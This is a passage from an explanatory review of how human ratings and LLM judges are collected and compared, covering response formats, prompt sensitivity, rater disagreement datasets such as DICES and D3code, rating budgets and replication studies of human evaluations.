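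Guerdan and colleagues express the missing information as a single number, β, the probability that a rater who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. Here the positive answer is "flag", so the share of raters who accept it is 0.3 + 0.7β. In the three rows, β is 0, 3/7 and 1. Collecting more votes improves the estimate of the 0.3 but gives no information about β. Guerdan and colleagues also prove that, in general, votes reveal the distribution of response sets only if the form has a separate option for every possible response set.

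A yes-or-no question needs only one more option, "maybe", with an instruction to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. The three options then cover every possible response set. A five-point scale has 31 possible response sets, so it's more practical to let raters tick several boxes.

The format also limits which labels a team can compute. These are the options for the middle row of the Oslo example:

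| Format | How ratings become a label | Label for the Oslo sentence | Way to compare with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Most common answer | Pass | Hit rate, kappa |
| Forced choice | Share choosing each answer | 30% flag, 70% pass | Distance between distributions |
| Response set | Every answer that at least half accept | Flag and pass | Comparison of the two lists |
| Response set | Share accepting each answer | 60% flag, 100% pass | Mean squared error |

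*Hit rate* is the share of items on which the judge's most common answer matches people's most common answer. Shares in the last row can add up to more than 100% because a rater may accept both answers.

### Which judge looks best

Even when people's votes stay the same, the choice of agreement measure can change which judge scores better. Suppose 30% of people flag the Oslo sentence and 70% don't. Judge A, asked many times, flags it 55% of the time, and judge B flags it 1% of the time. By hit rate, B is right and A is wrong. Another common measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures the distance between distributions. It is the sum of h × log(h/j) over the answers, where h is the share of people who gave an answer and j is the judge's share. The divergence is 0.13 for A and 0.78 for B, so A is better by this measure. B scores badly because it almost never gives an answer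 that 30% of people gave.

Guerdan and colleagues tested how much such choices matter on 11 rating tasks, including relevance, fluency, factual consistency and toxicity. They gave each judge every item ten times in each format. For each agreement measure, they then picked the judge that scored best and checked how well it would decide which texts to filter out and estimate how common a property is.

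On toxicity, the ranking of judges nearly reversed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight judges on forced-choice agreement, but its filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than those of Mistral Small, which ranked seventh on forced choice. (These figures are from a preprint. The final paper has nine judges and reports a largest loss of 31%.) On the fluency of summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first on one forced-choice measure, but its estimate of the share of texts that were fluent was off by 28 percentage points more than that of the best available judge. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the same judge ranked first either way.

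The rankings change because judges respond differently when two answers seem acceptable. For fluency, β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across judges. Two judges that accept the same answers can therefore vote differently, and a judge can match people's votes while accepting quite different answers.

This evidence has a large gap. The datasets contained only forced-choice ratings from people, so the team had to assume values of β for the human raters, and used the range it had measured in the judges. The 30% loss therefore depends on an assumption about how people resolve doubtful cases, which nobody has checked. The comparison also favored the winning measure, mean squared error on response sets, because it compares the share of raters who accept each answer, and both jobs use those same shares. Since that measure was likely to win, the size of the losses is more informative than which measure won.

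Kullback–Leibler divergence, taken from people to judge as above, did nearly as well as the response-set measure as long as β for people stayed below about 0.2 to 0.3. The reverse direction did worse. So a team with only forced-choice data and mostly clear-cut items can probably keep its form and change only the measure. When many items were doubtful, collecting both formats on 100 items was enough to estimate β and recover most of the benefit. Ticking several boxes may take raters more effort, which is another reason to start with a small sample.

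Most evaluations keep only the judge's most likely score, which also loses information, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible score. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that the mean score, weighted by those probabilities, consistently beat the most likely score. Using the mean requires no extra human ratings.

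### Changing the question

Other researchers leave the text alone and reword the question. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, had language models compare two descriptions of business models and pick A or B. They used the same two descriptions throughout and report that design choices moved the results by 12 to 85 percentage points. Their individual comparisons cover a wider range:

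| Change to the prompt | Shift in the probability of picking A |
|---|---|
| "More likely to succeed" becomes "a better idea" | 0.3 points |
| "More likely to succeed" becomes "better written" | 12.7 points |
| The model answers as a founder, not an investor | 15.8 points |
| The model answers as an environmental activist, not a founder | 85.1 points |
| Synonyms replace some words | 3.2 points |
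| Nouns replace verbs | 16.5 points |
| Clauses change places | 8.4 to 28.1 points, depending on the wording it is compared with |
| A famous backer replaces an unknown one | about 13 points |

Not all of these shifts are faults. A well-written plan can be a bad business, so a judge should sometimes answer differently when the question is about writing. The 85-point shift comes from swapping a founder for an environmental activist, a large change that an evaluator would not make by accident. The worrying shifts are in the rows where the meaning stays the same, and they range from 3 to 28 points. The endorsement effect is also a fault, unless the evaluator wants Peter Thiel's approval to count as evidence.

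Results vary even when the prompt stays the same. Over 100 runs of one prompt, GPT-4o's probability of picking A ranged from 0.68 to 0.92. Single runs of two differently worded prompts could therefore differ by 20 percentage points even if the wording had no effect, so Camuffo and colleagues repeated each of these prompts 20 times.

Changing the model had a large effect too. Gemini 2.0 Flash picked A in all 20 of its runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 15% of its runs, and four other models in between 75% and 85% of theirs. The answer format mattered for some models. GPT-4o mini almost always answered "no" when asked whether A was better than B, but leaned towards "yes" on a five-point scale or a scale from 0 to 100. In a separate comparison of two ventures, telling GPT-5 to reason for longer raised its average score from 55 to 65 and increased the spread of the scores.

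The main weakness is that the wording, role and model results all come from one pair of texts. If the two business models are about equally good, small changes in wording will easily change the verdict, while the verdict on a pair with an obvious winner might not change at all. Using one pair also makes the reported agreement between models, an average kappa of 0.026, close to meaningless, because kappa is supposed to show whether raters distinguish the same items, and here there was only one item to rate. The experiment shows that such shifts can happen, but measuring their typical size would require running the same prompts on a few hundred pairs.

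### Unclear tasks and weak models

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, propose a way to decide whether to rewrite the definition or use a better model when a judge disagrees with people. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 label four sets of educational texts on ordered scales, such as how far a teacher's reply builds on what a student said. Two graduate students labelled a small part of each set from the same instructions. The researchers reason that if people with relevant training and no time pressure also depart from the reference labels, the task is probably unclear.

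The method separates near misses, one level away from the reference label, from errors of two levels or more. For each type, let h be the share of items on which the people err and m the share on which the model errs. The part of the model's error that the method blames on the task is

task part = m × h / (h + m)

and the remainder is the model's own. Going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 reduced the model's own part, while the task part changed by less than one percentage point on every task. Better prompts had the same pattern of effects. Xu and colleagues conclude that the task part is a limit which neither better models nor better prompts will remove.

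The formula would produce much of that pattern whatever the truth was. Suppose people err on 20% of items and the old model on 30%. The formula divides the model's 30 points of error into a task part of 12 and a model part of 18. If a new model errs on 20%, both parts become 10. The formula therefore attributes eight of the ten points of improvement to the model's own errors, without anyone examining the items. It also doesn't account for whether people and the model err on the *same* items, which one would expect if those items were unclear. For a model that made no errors, the task part would be zero, so it can't be a limit in any strict sense.

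The raw results are more useful than the split. On the task about building on a student's words, most human errors were near misses, and 200 extra labelled examples helped the model substantially. On a task of classifying teachers' moves in maths tutoring, no prompting method helped much, although people matched the reference labels better there than on any other task. All the prompts included the full codebook, and some added examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning. Xu's team suggests that examples can clarify the boundary between neighbouring levels but can't correct a confused concept. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from only four tasks and two annotators.

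### Edits that should change the verdict

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* used a more direct test, keeping the definition fixed and editing the text. Its judges mostly ignored harmless edits, as they should, but also missed about two-thirds of the edits that changed the construct.

The construct was whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. In the sentence "the new tests may have reduced payment failures in March", one type of edit widened the claim's scope, for instance by replacing "in March" with "this year". Another made the claim stronger, for instance by changing "may have reduced" to "reduced". Harmless edits changed the word order, tone or formatting. Three people labelled all 478 edited pairs without knowing which sentence was the original, and an edit counted as a change of construct only if most of them judged it to be one.

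Judges detected changes of scope more often (38.3%) than changes of strength (26.2%), and this was true of all seven judges. They did worst when an edit removed a hedge such as "may", detecting 21% of those edits. This matters for meeting summaries, where changing "we might ship on Friday" to "we ship on Friday" is an easy and serious mistake.

Still, the judges changed their verdicts about six times as often after a real change as after a harmless one. The share of real changes that led to a different verdict ranged from 9% for Llama 4 Scout to 56% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Part of the shortfall comes from the set-up, in which judges gave graded scores and the researchers chose a cutoff for each judge that left at least 90% of verdicts unchanged after harmless edits. A looser cutoff would have detected more real changes but also produced more false alarms.

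A judge can do badly on this test and still agree with published human labels. In the same paper, simple programs trained only on surface features, such as length and punctuation, picked the answer people had preferred in 67.4% of pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, a well-known benchmark. Guessing would give 50%. Either people prefer certain lengths and formats, or the votes contain a shortcut that has little to do with quality. Either way, agreeing with those votes two-thirds of the time does not show that a judge understood the answers.

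### Do stricter instructions help?

The optimistic view is that most disagreement comes from poor instructions. Röttger's guidelines support this view, as does the study by Valjakka and colleagues, in which changing the criterion in the prompt removed most of GPT-5.4's overestimate of the error rate. If this view is right, a team that finds low agreement should rewrite its guidelines before considering statistical models.

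More careful instructions often reduce disagreement at first, but some gaps in them are hard to foresee. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, one type of supposedly harmless edit padded sentences with extra words, and annotators kept saying that the padding changed the claim. This was reasonable, because phrases like "as is well known" assert something. The team removed such phrases with an automatic filter, and the share of padded sentences that most annotators thought had changed meaning fell from 67% to 11%. Agreement between the annotators did not improve (0.60 before, 0.57 after). For 32 of 46 sentences, one annotator still said that explaining a name more precisely changed the claim, while the other two almost never did. The codebook had no rule about it. The annotator was competent and agreed with the others 88% of the time on the main batch.

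Another rule would probably settle that case. But the team found the gap in the instructions only by having several people label the same items and looking at who disagreed, so even a team that intends to fix everything with instructions needs separate ratings from several people.

The length of a definition doesn't reliably predict how well it works. Of the two meeting-summary studies, the one that defined hallucination in one sentence reported higher agreement than the one that gave raters a training course. The studies used different data, so this doesn't prove that short definitions are better, but it suggests that one clear sentence can be enough when raters already mostly agree on what the term means.

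If the optimistic view is right, people and language models should also agree when they read the same criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, gave identical *rubrics* (lists of criteria with a description of each level) to three language models and Jev, a cheaper classifier that returns only probabilities. On all seven sets of texts with graded criteria, these four judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. For ratings of chatbot replies, the average weighted kappa was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and people.

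Identical wording thus made the judges consistent without making them agree with people. On a set of essays by English learners, human raters put 36% of ratings in the top two levels, while no language-model judge put more than about 4% there. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions the rubric doesn't state, such as how much to forgive in a learner's essay, but they call this explanation exploratory. A simpler explanation, not yet ruled out, is that the human raters had read each benchmark's original instructions rather than the researchers' version. The rubric's wording can't be the whole problem either, because another classifier, Perplexity's Decider, used the same wording and matched the essay labels 51.0% of the time, about as often as the raters matched one another (51.4%). Nobody has explained why it did so much better.

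The evidence is mixed on whether splitting a rubric into separate questions improves evaluation. Rao and Callison-Burch cite earlier work as showing that CheckEval, a method that turns criteria into yes-or-no checklists, raises agreement. In their own experiment, the main conclusions were the same whether a language model read the whole rubric at once or one criterion at a time, and reading it all at once was cheaper. Camuffo and colleagues did find differences in individual scores. When GPT-4o rated a venture on ten criteria, its score for the structure of the summary differed by 15 points out of 100 depending on whether it rated the criteria together or separately. These results are compatible, because individual scores can change substantially without changing how well a judge matches people overall. The shifts matter more to a team that reports each criterion separately.

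The drawback of a strict definition is usually that it omits relevant cases, as the list of demeaning patterns omitted slurs. Itemized rubrics carry the same risk, since a fault that isn't on the list doesn't lower the score.

A made-up example shows how agreement can hide this. Suppose 100 summaries each contain one fault, and a checklist of wrong names, dates and figures covers the faults in 70 of them. A rater with the checklist spots 95% of the covered faults and none of the others, finding about 67. A rater asked "is anything in this summary wrong?" spots 75% of all the faults, finding 75. If raters err independently, two raters with the checklist agree on 93% of the summaries, while two with the open question agree on only 63%. If the team chose the method with higher agreement, it would use the checklist and miss more faults.

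None of these experiments measured that loss, though doing so would be simple. A team could keep the checklist, add the open question at the end, and count the faults that appear only in the answers to that question. If many are of one kind, such as invented complaints from a client, the checklist needs an item for it.

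## Datasets with many raters per item

If one of three raters gives an odd answer, it could be a slip, a strict reading of the definition, or a view that a third of the public shares. To tell these apart, researchers need many ratings of the same items and a record of who gave each one.

Knowing which rater gave each label matters as much as having many raters. Suppose that in each of two teams, four raters check the same four summaries for hallucinations, and every summary gets two flags. In the first team, two raters flag all four summaries and the other two flag none. In the second, each rater flags two summaries, and a different pair flags each summary. Anonymous vote counts can't distinguish the two teams, but their raters disagree for different reasons. The first team's raters differ in severity, so a fifth rater would probably report a hallucination rate near 0% or near 100%. The second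 team's raters disagree about particular summaries, so a fifth rater would probably report a rate around 50%.

A large pool of raters also lets researchers simulate small studies. They can repeatedly draw five of a hundred raters and see how much the result varies between draws.

### DICES, D3code and the Stanford toxicity data

| | DICES-350 | D3code | Stanford toxicity data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 350 chatbot conversations | 4,554 social media comments | 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan |
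| Raters | 123, or 104 after quality checks | 4,309 | 17,280 |
| Ratings per item | 123, or 104 | At least 24 | 5 |
| Who rates what | Everyone rates everything | Each person rates 40 comments | The same five people rate a batch of 20 |
| Question | Is it safe? | How offensive is it? | How toxic is it? |

Only DICES contains text from an AI system. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) uses conversations in which someone tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. The raters all lived in the United States, and the team recruited them to balance age groups, genders and ethnic groups. Each rater answered 16 questions per conversation, on topics such as harm, bias and misinformation, and a single "yes" made that rater's overall verdict "unsafe".

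This rule has the same weakness as SummPT's one-of-three rule. If a rater has a 1% chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each question, independently, that rater will call about 15% of safe conversations "unsafe". Of all the verdicts, 33% were "unsafe", so such errors could account for a fair part of them.

Safety experts labelled the same conversations and disagreed with the raters' majority on 34% of them. On 30% of all conversations, the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe". With 104 raters, chance differences in who took part can explain only some of that gap. The experts also write the guidelines for safety ratings, so they may have a stricter standard than the public.

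For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited people from 21 countries in eight regions, and at least three raters from each region rated every comment, all of which are in English. The toxicity data come from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021), whose raters were Americans recruited through a crowdwork site. Only 15% of the comments in the toxicity data got five identical ratings on the five-point scale, and nearly all of those were rated "not at all toxic". People would disagree less about an ordinary sample, because both teams deliberately picked many contentious comments.

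### How much disagreement follows age, gender or country

Some items divide groups of raters sharply. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a DICES conversation in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Because the groups are small, a 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 7 to 60 percentage points. The researchers also chose this conversation to illustrate their point. The gap between women (61%) and men (55%) is well within what chance could produce.

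Differences are smaller when averaged over many items. Kumar's team estimated how the odds of calling a random comment toxic vary with a rater's traits, holding the other traits constant. The last column below converts the odds to percentages, assuming the comparison group flags 30% of comments.

| Trait | Compared with | Odds ratio | Share flagged if the comparison group flags 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
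| Religion very important | Not important | 1.84 | 44% |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 41% |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 | 39% |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 | 36% |
| Aged 18–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.24 | 35% |
| Ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 | 33% |
| Female | Male | 0.95 (not significant) | 29% |
| Has witnessed toxic content | Has not | 0.78 | 25% |

Because of these differences, a team that recruited only young LGBTQ+ raters would get a noticeably higher toxicity rate. However, religion and personal experience matter more here than age, gender or ethnicity, the traits researchers usually balance.

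In D3code, raters did not agree much more with people from their own region than with people from other regions. The agreement coefficients ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 within regions and from 0.09 to 0.11 across them. Almost all of the disagreement is therefore also present among people from the same region, so country or region does not explain most of it. Part of it may come from the instructions, since half of the raters got a definition of extremely offensive language and half did not.

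Davani and colleagues also grouped raters by their answers to a questionnaire about moral values. This produced both the group with the highest internal agreement (0.18) and the group with the lowest (0.07). Members of the group that endorsed the moral statements least agreed less with one another than with everyone else.

The paper lists comments that a majority of raters found offensive in each of four regions but in none of the other four. With three raters per region, such splits can easily arise by chance, so they are not strong evidence of cultural differences. If every rater had an even chance of calling a comment offensive, the eight regional majorities would split four to four 27% of the time.

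Two further results suggest that a person's own ratings are more useful than their demographic group for predicting how they will rate. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, trained models to predict individual raters' toxicity labels, and adding the raters' sociodemographic traits did not significantly improve the predictions. The models already learned from each rater's own labels, so this doesn't mean that the traits are unrelated to the labels. Kumar and colleagues adjusted the threshold at which an existing toxicity classifier flags a comment. Giving each person a separate threshold improved accuracy by 86% on average, while using one threshold per demographic group improved it by 22%. An individual threshold can fit chance patterns in a few ratings, so the true advantage may be smaller.

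### Asking the same person twice

Apparent differences of opinion between raters may partly be inconsistency. Suppose two raters have identical views but each presses the wrong button on 10% of yes-or-no items. They will disagree with each other on 18% of the items, and each would contradict their own earlier answers equally often if asked again. If two raters disagree on 30% of items and each contradicts their own earlier answers on 18%, their views differ on only about 19% of items.

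This subtraction requires repeated ratings, which the three datasets were not designed to supply. DICES-350 has one verdict from each person on each conversation they rated. Its companion set of 990 conversations went through two rounds of rating, and 13 people took part in both, which might allow a small test.

The closest evidence is from another field. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) reports two studies in which people judged the same moral scenarios more than once, and gives a stability level for each participant. But someone who changes their answer to a moral dilemma may still be consistent about whether a date appears in a transcript, so a team would need to measure stability on its own task. It could mix 20 already-rated summaries into a later session, held long enough after the first that raters are unlikely to remember their answers.

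### Disagreement as error and as information

Some researchers treat disagreement between raters as error. They assume that each item has one right label, and they try to recover it by voting, discussion or dropping the hard items. Others assume that people can reasonably differ, so they treat disagreement as information and keep the whole spread of answers. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that the choice should depend on the task. If two people count the name "Susan" in a document and get different totals, at least one has miscounted. If they differ on whether a remark is sexist, both may be reporting their honest judgement. Many tasks fall somewhere between these, and I'd guess that most hallucination checks do too by Kraus and Kroll's criteria.

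Kraus and Kroll also warn against using ever more detailed rules to force raters to agree. They describe a UCLA project that sorted television programmes by how violent they were. Its raters agreed well, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Because every dataset contains accidental errors, Kraus and Kroll also reject the opposite extreme, in which some researchers count every answer as equally valid.

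A majority vote discards information under either view. If disagreement is error, the vote discards how certain each label is. Suppose both answers are equally likely beforehand and each of five raters is right 80% of the time, independently. A label with a 5–0 vote is then almost certainly right, while one with a 3–2 vote has a 20% chance of being wrong, but the two look the same once only the majority label is kept. The team also loses the record of who was outvoted, which would help it find careless raters.

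If disagreement among raters is information, a majority vote loses some of it by discarding the minority's view. Which view is in the minority can depend on which raters are chosen. For example, if a pool contained only Black and White raters, and each group judged the lynching conversation as it did in DICES, a majority would rate the conversation "unsafe" only if more than about 42% of the pool were Black.

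Quality checks can have a similar effect. For the wider DICES data, the researchers screened for raters who rushed, kept giving the same answer, or disagreed with others unusually often. They sensibly inspected each flagged rater's answers before removing anyone, but flagging raters for disagreement is risky in a dataset meant to capture diverse views.

Estimating a population mean doesn't require keeping the full distribution of ratings for each item. If a company wants to know how often a randomly chosen user would find a randomly chosen answer unsafe, the right estimate is the average of all the individual verdicts. If 40% of people would find each answer unsafe, averaging their verdicts gives 40%, while averaging the majority votes gives 0%.

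An average rating describes only the population that the raters represent. DICES has roughly balanced groups, so its plain average describes an evenly mixed population, and an estimate for all American adults would need weights. An average also can't show whether 40% of people object to every answer or everyone objects to 40% of the answers. The difference matters to a company that wants its chatbot to be acceptable to every large group of users.

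### One person's ratings are not independent

Even a simple average needs an error bar that accounts for the choice of raters. If the same K raters each rate all N items, the variance of the average is

variance = (item variance) / N + (rater variance) / K + (remaining variance) / (N × K)

The rater variance comes from differences in severity, and adding items doesn't reduce it. Suppose raters' flagging rates differ with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and five raters each rate 200 items. Severity alone contributes a standard error of 10/√5, or about 4.5 points. An analyst who treats the 1,000 ratings as coming from 1,000 different people would calculate 10/√1000, or about 0.3 points, making the error bar far too short and p-values too low.

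Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, treated ratings as independent from item to item and listed this as a key limitation. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how much the assumption matters. They used the *bootstrap*, which builds many artificial datasets by drawing from a real one with replacement, and compared three ways of drawing:

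- Draw a set of items and a set of raters, and use those raters for every item. This matches DICES, where everyone rated everything.
- Draw the items, then draw raters separately for each item from the people who rated it. This ignores that one person rated many items.
- Draw whole batches, then items and raters within each batch. This matches the toxicity data, where the same five people shared 20 comments.

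Each artificial dataset served as the reference for comparing two systems that assign labels, such as toxicity classifiers or automated judges. The better system's labels were another draw of human ratings for the same items. The worse system's labels came from a similar draw, with a fixed share replaced at random. The researchers then mixed the two systems' labels to see what score differences arise when neither system is better. The p-value is the share of those differences that exceed the ones from the real comparison. Since one system is worse by construction, the test should detect it, and the question is how many ratings that takes.

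On the toxicity data, keeping the batches together raised the number of ratings considerably:

| Score | 30% of labels replaced: raters drawn per item | 30%: batches kept | 20% of labels replaced: raters drawn per item | 20%: batches kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority vote | 500 | 2,500 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Mean absolute error | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Items on which the better system is closer ("wins") | 500 | 2,500 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
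| Precision | 1,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 5,000 |

The fivefold increase for accuracy is approximate because the team tested only certain budgets, such as 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 ratings. The true increase could be from about twofold to tenfold.

On DICES, the number of extra ratings needed with the same raters throughout depended more on how different the systems were. With 30% of labels replaced, 5,000 ratings were enough for accuracy under both methods, although the p-value was 0.045 with the same raters throughout and 0.019 with raters drawn separately. With 20% replaced, 25,000 ratings were enough for accuracy with raters drawn separately, but even 50,000, the largest budget tested, were not enough with the same raters throughout.

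These costs may be too high for some evaluations. The simulation draws separate raters for each system, so a severe rater can affect one system and not the other. If the same people rate both systems, much of their severity cancels out when one system's score is subtracted from the other's. Another cheap remedy is to spread the work over more people. In the example above, using 50 raters with 20 items each would reduce the severity part of the standard error from 4.5 points to 1.4 with the same number of ratings, though the team would have to train ten times as many people. The team could also use a statistical model that estimates each rater's severity.

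### More items or more raters

A team that can afford 1,000 ratings could have 1,000 items rated once each or 50 items rated 20 times each. Korn and Welty compare this to judging a restaurant by asking 1,000 people to try one meal each, or 20 people to try the same 50 meals. The better choice depends on which score the team computes from the ratings.

Suppose people split 60–40 over whether a comment is toxic. System A's labels also split 60–40, and system B's split 80–20, so A represents people better. With one human rating and one label from each system, A matches the human 52% of the time and B matches 56%, so the worse system scores higher. With hundreds of ratings and labels, both systems' majority labels match the human majority, so their accuracy is the same. A score that compares the full distributions, such as *total variation* (here, the sum of the differences between the shares),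 gives 0 for A and 0.4 for B. But it needs many ratings per item, because a single rating always gives a 100–0 split.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, tested this on simulated ratings modelled on five datasets, with a worse system that was 30% noise. These are the smallest budgets that gave a significant result, and the number of raters per item that worked best:

| Data | Accuracy | Total variation |
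|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| DICES | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| D3code | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |

Following the advice to use many raters per item can leave too few items to reveal where a system fails. With 500 ratings at 80 per item, the DICES design has only six conversations. For one set of tweets about jobs, the best design for total variation was 250 ratings at 240 per item, which amounts to a single tweet. Such designs can work in the simulation because the worse system is worse on every kind of item. Real systems fail on particular kinds of text, and a team that tested a summariser on six meetings could easily miss a weakness on technical discussions, for example. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one kind of noise.

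For total variation on D3code, 140 raters per item gave the lowest p-value, but seven gave the narrowest confidence interval. A team that wants to report the size of a difference may therefore need a different design from one that only wants to show that a difference exists.

Homan and colleagues explain why some metrics benefit more than others from extra raters. If system A's error on an item is 0.10 and B's is 0.12, A still wins if its error changes to 0.11, so measuring each error more precisely barely improves a count of wins. Mean absolute error changes with every such shift, so it benefits more from extra raters. Their budgets are also much larger than those in *Forest vs Tree*. With 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings, to detect a difference in mean absolute error. This is probably mainly because they were looking for smaller differences between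 systems, so the budgets in *Forest vs Tree* may be too small for comparing two similar systems.

### How disagreement can flatter an automated judge

Human disagreement also affects how good an automated judge appears. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, showed this with judges that are now old. In one test, Claude 3 Sonnet decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on about 10,000 items with five human labels each. Overall, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.70 among people and 0.72 between the human majority and the judge's most common answer, so the judge seemed to be as good as a person. The picture changed when the researchers separated the items by how far people agreed:

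| Items | Alpha among people | Alpha between human majority and judge |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree (58% of items) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Only three or fewer agree (16%) | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The judge did comparatively well only on items that people disagreed about. Its answers to those items were also very consistent, with an alpha of 0.93 across repeated runs, so one could not tell from them that the items were contentious.

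If two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, even a judge that answers at random must agree with one of them. On such questions, the judge's agreement with the people can't be lower than their agreement with each other, so a random judge looks better when a dataset contains more of these questions.

The judge appears more accurate than people partly because it is compared with their majority, while they are compared with one another. Suppose five people and a judge are equally accurate, each independently right on 80% of yes-or-no items. Two people agree on 68% of the items. The majority of the five is right on 94%, so the judge agrees with the majority on about 77%.

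Elangovan's team recommends reporting results separately for items with high and low human agreement. This exposes a weak judge, but comparing the judge with people on the high-agreement items is unfair to the judge. People score a perfect 1.00 there because the researchers selected items on which the raters agreed, and a sixth rater would probably have scored lower.

Later studies have addressed parts of this problem. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* uses a matched human baseline, and Guerdan and colleagues use response sets. A team with several ratings per item can also make a fair comparison without new data. It can set aside one person's ratings, take the majority of the rest, and check whether the judge or that person matches the majority more often.

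## Human evaluations that were run again

Resampling the ratings in one dataset shows how much a result depends on which members of a pool took part, but not what happens when another lab recruits new people a few years later and runs the whole evaluation again. To find that out, Belz, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) proposed a *shared task*, in which several research groups work on the same problem. It ran as ReproGen in 2021 and 2022 and as ReproNLP from 2023 to 2025. Participation was small at first, with five teams in *The 2022 Reprogen Shared Task On Reproducibility Of Evaluations In NLG* (Belz, Shimorina and colleagues, 2022). Many of the later repetitions come from ReproHum, a project led by Anya Belz with about 20 partner labs. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest and probably last round, which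 has eight repetitions of six experiments.

### Most evaluations can't be repeated

In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) searched five years of papers from ACL, a leading conference, and the journal TACL for human evaluations to repeat. They dropped papers with no new human evaluation, and those whose evaluation needed specialist raters such as doctors, followed people over a long period, or would have cost more than about $2,000 in payments to raters. Fewer than 5% of the remaining papers had made enough detail public to repeat the experiment, so the team wrote to the authors.

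| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Found by the search | 177 |
| Suitable and affordable | 116 |
| Authors replied | 45 |
| Authors sent enough to start | 20 |
| All the recorded details were clear | 15 |

The final 15 are 13% of the 116 suitable papers. For 71 papers, nobody answered. Authors who answered but couldn't help had most often left their positions, usually as graduate students, and hadn't kept the files. Some company researchers couldn't share theirs for business reasons.

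The missing details were often basic. *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) checked 26 experiments from a random sample of papers, using only public information. The number of participants was clear for 14 of them, and only five made clear whether raters had seen a definition of the quality they were rating.

The team then chose six experiments to repeat. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (Thomson, Reiter and Belz, 2024) reports flaws in all six. In one, the analysis code kept only the last error an annotator marked in each sentence. In another, the researchers based the final results on the ratings of the one person they considered most experienced. One paper reported 50 inputs for each of two conditions when there were 25.

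A seventh experiment had a flaw that made its raters look more reliable. The researchers threw out any rating more than one median absolute deviation (a measure of spread) from the median, where the usual limit is three. If four people score a sentence 2, 2, 1 and 0, this rule removes the 0, which raises the measured agreement.

Because repeating a flawed experiment exactly would repeat the flaw, the team decided to correct and standardise experiments where necessary, have two labs run each one, and compare their results. The 2025 overview also compares the new scores with the original ones.

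### What stays the same

ReproHum's *Information for authors of papers that we would like to reproduce* asks for the texts that raters saw, the form they filled in, details about them, and the cost. The labs repeat only the human evaluation, so the new raters see the same texts as the original raters. Each repetition covers one quality on one dataset. The lab recruits new people of the same type, such as students or crowdworkers, and tries to keep the original instructions and rating scale. It must not contact the original authors or discuss the work with the other lab, since either could influence the result.

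Some changes to the original evaluation are unavoidable. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023) repeats an evaluation of a tool that detects translation errors, but only for English–German, because the team had no skilled raters for English–Chinese. Pay can also change, because ReproHum has its own rule for fair pay. In its first batch, the project tried to settle every unclear detail of the original procedure, but it later gave up because this was infeasible. For the 2024 and 2025 rounds, the labs drafted a sensible solution for each gap, which both labs then used.

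### Measuring how close two runs are

*Reproducibility* here means how close the results of repeated measurements are when some of the conditions change. For single scores, the project uses a version of the *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Belz (2025), in *QRA++*, gives the formula, written here as a percentage:

CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4n)) × s* / m

Here n is the number of runs, m is their mean score, and s* is the standard deviation corrected for small samples. Scales that don't start at zero have to be shifted so that they do.

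One system scored 4.71 out of 5 for readability in the original study and 3.85 when another lab repeated the evaluation. The scale starts at 1, so subtracting 1 from each score gives 3.71 and 2.85, with a mean of 3.28. The ordinary standard deviation of two numbers is their difference divided by √2, which is 0.608 here. Dividing by 0.798, the correction for two runs, gives an s* of 0.762. CV* is then 100 × 1.125 × 0.762 / 3.28, or about 26.1.

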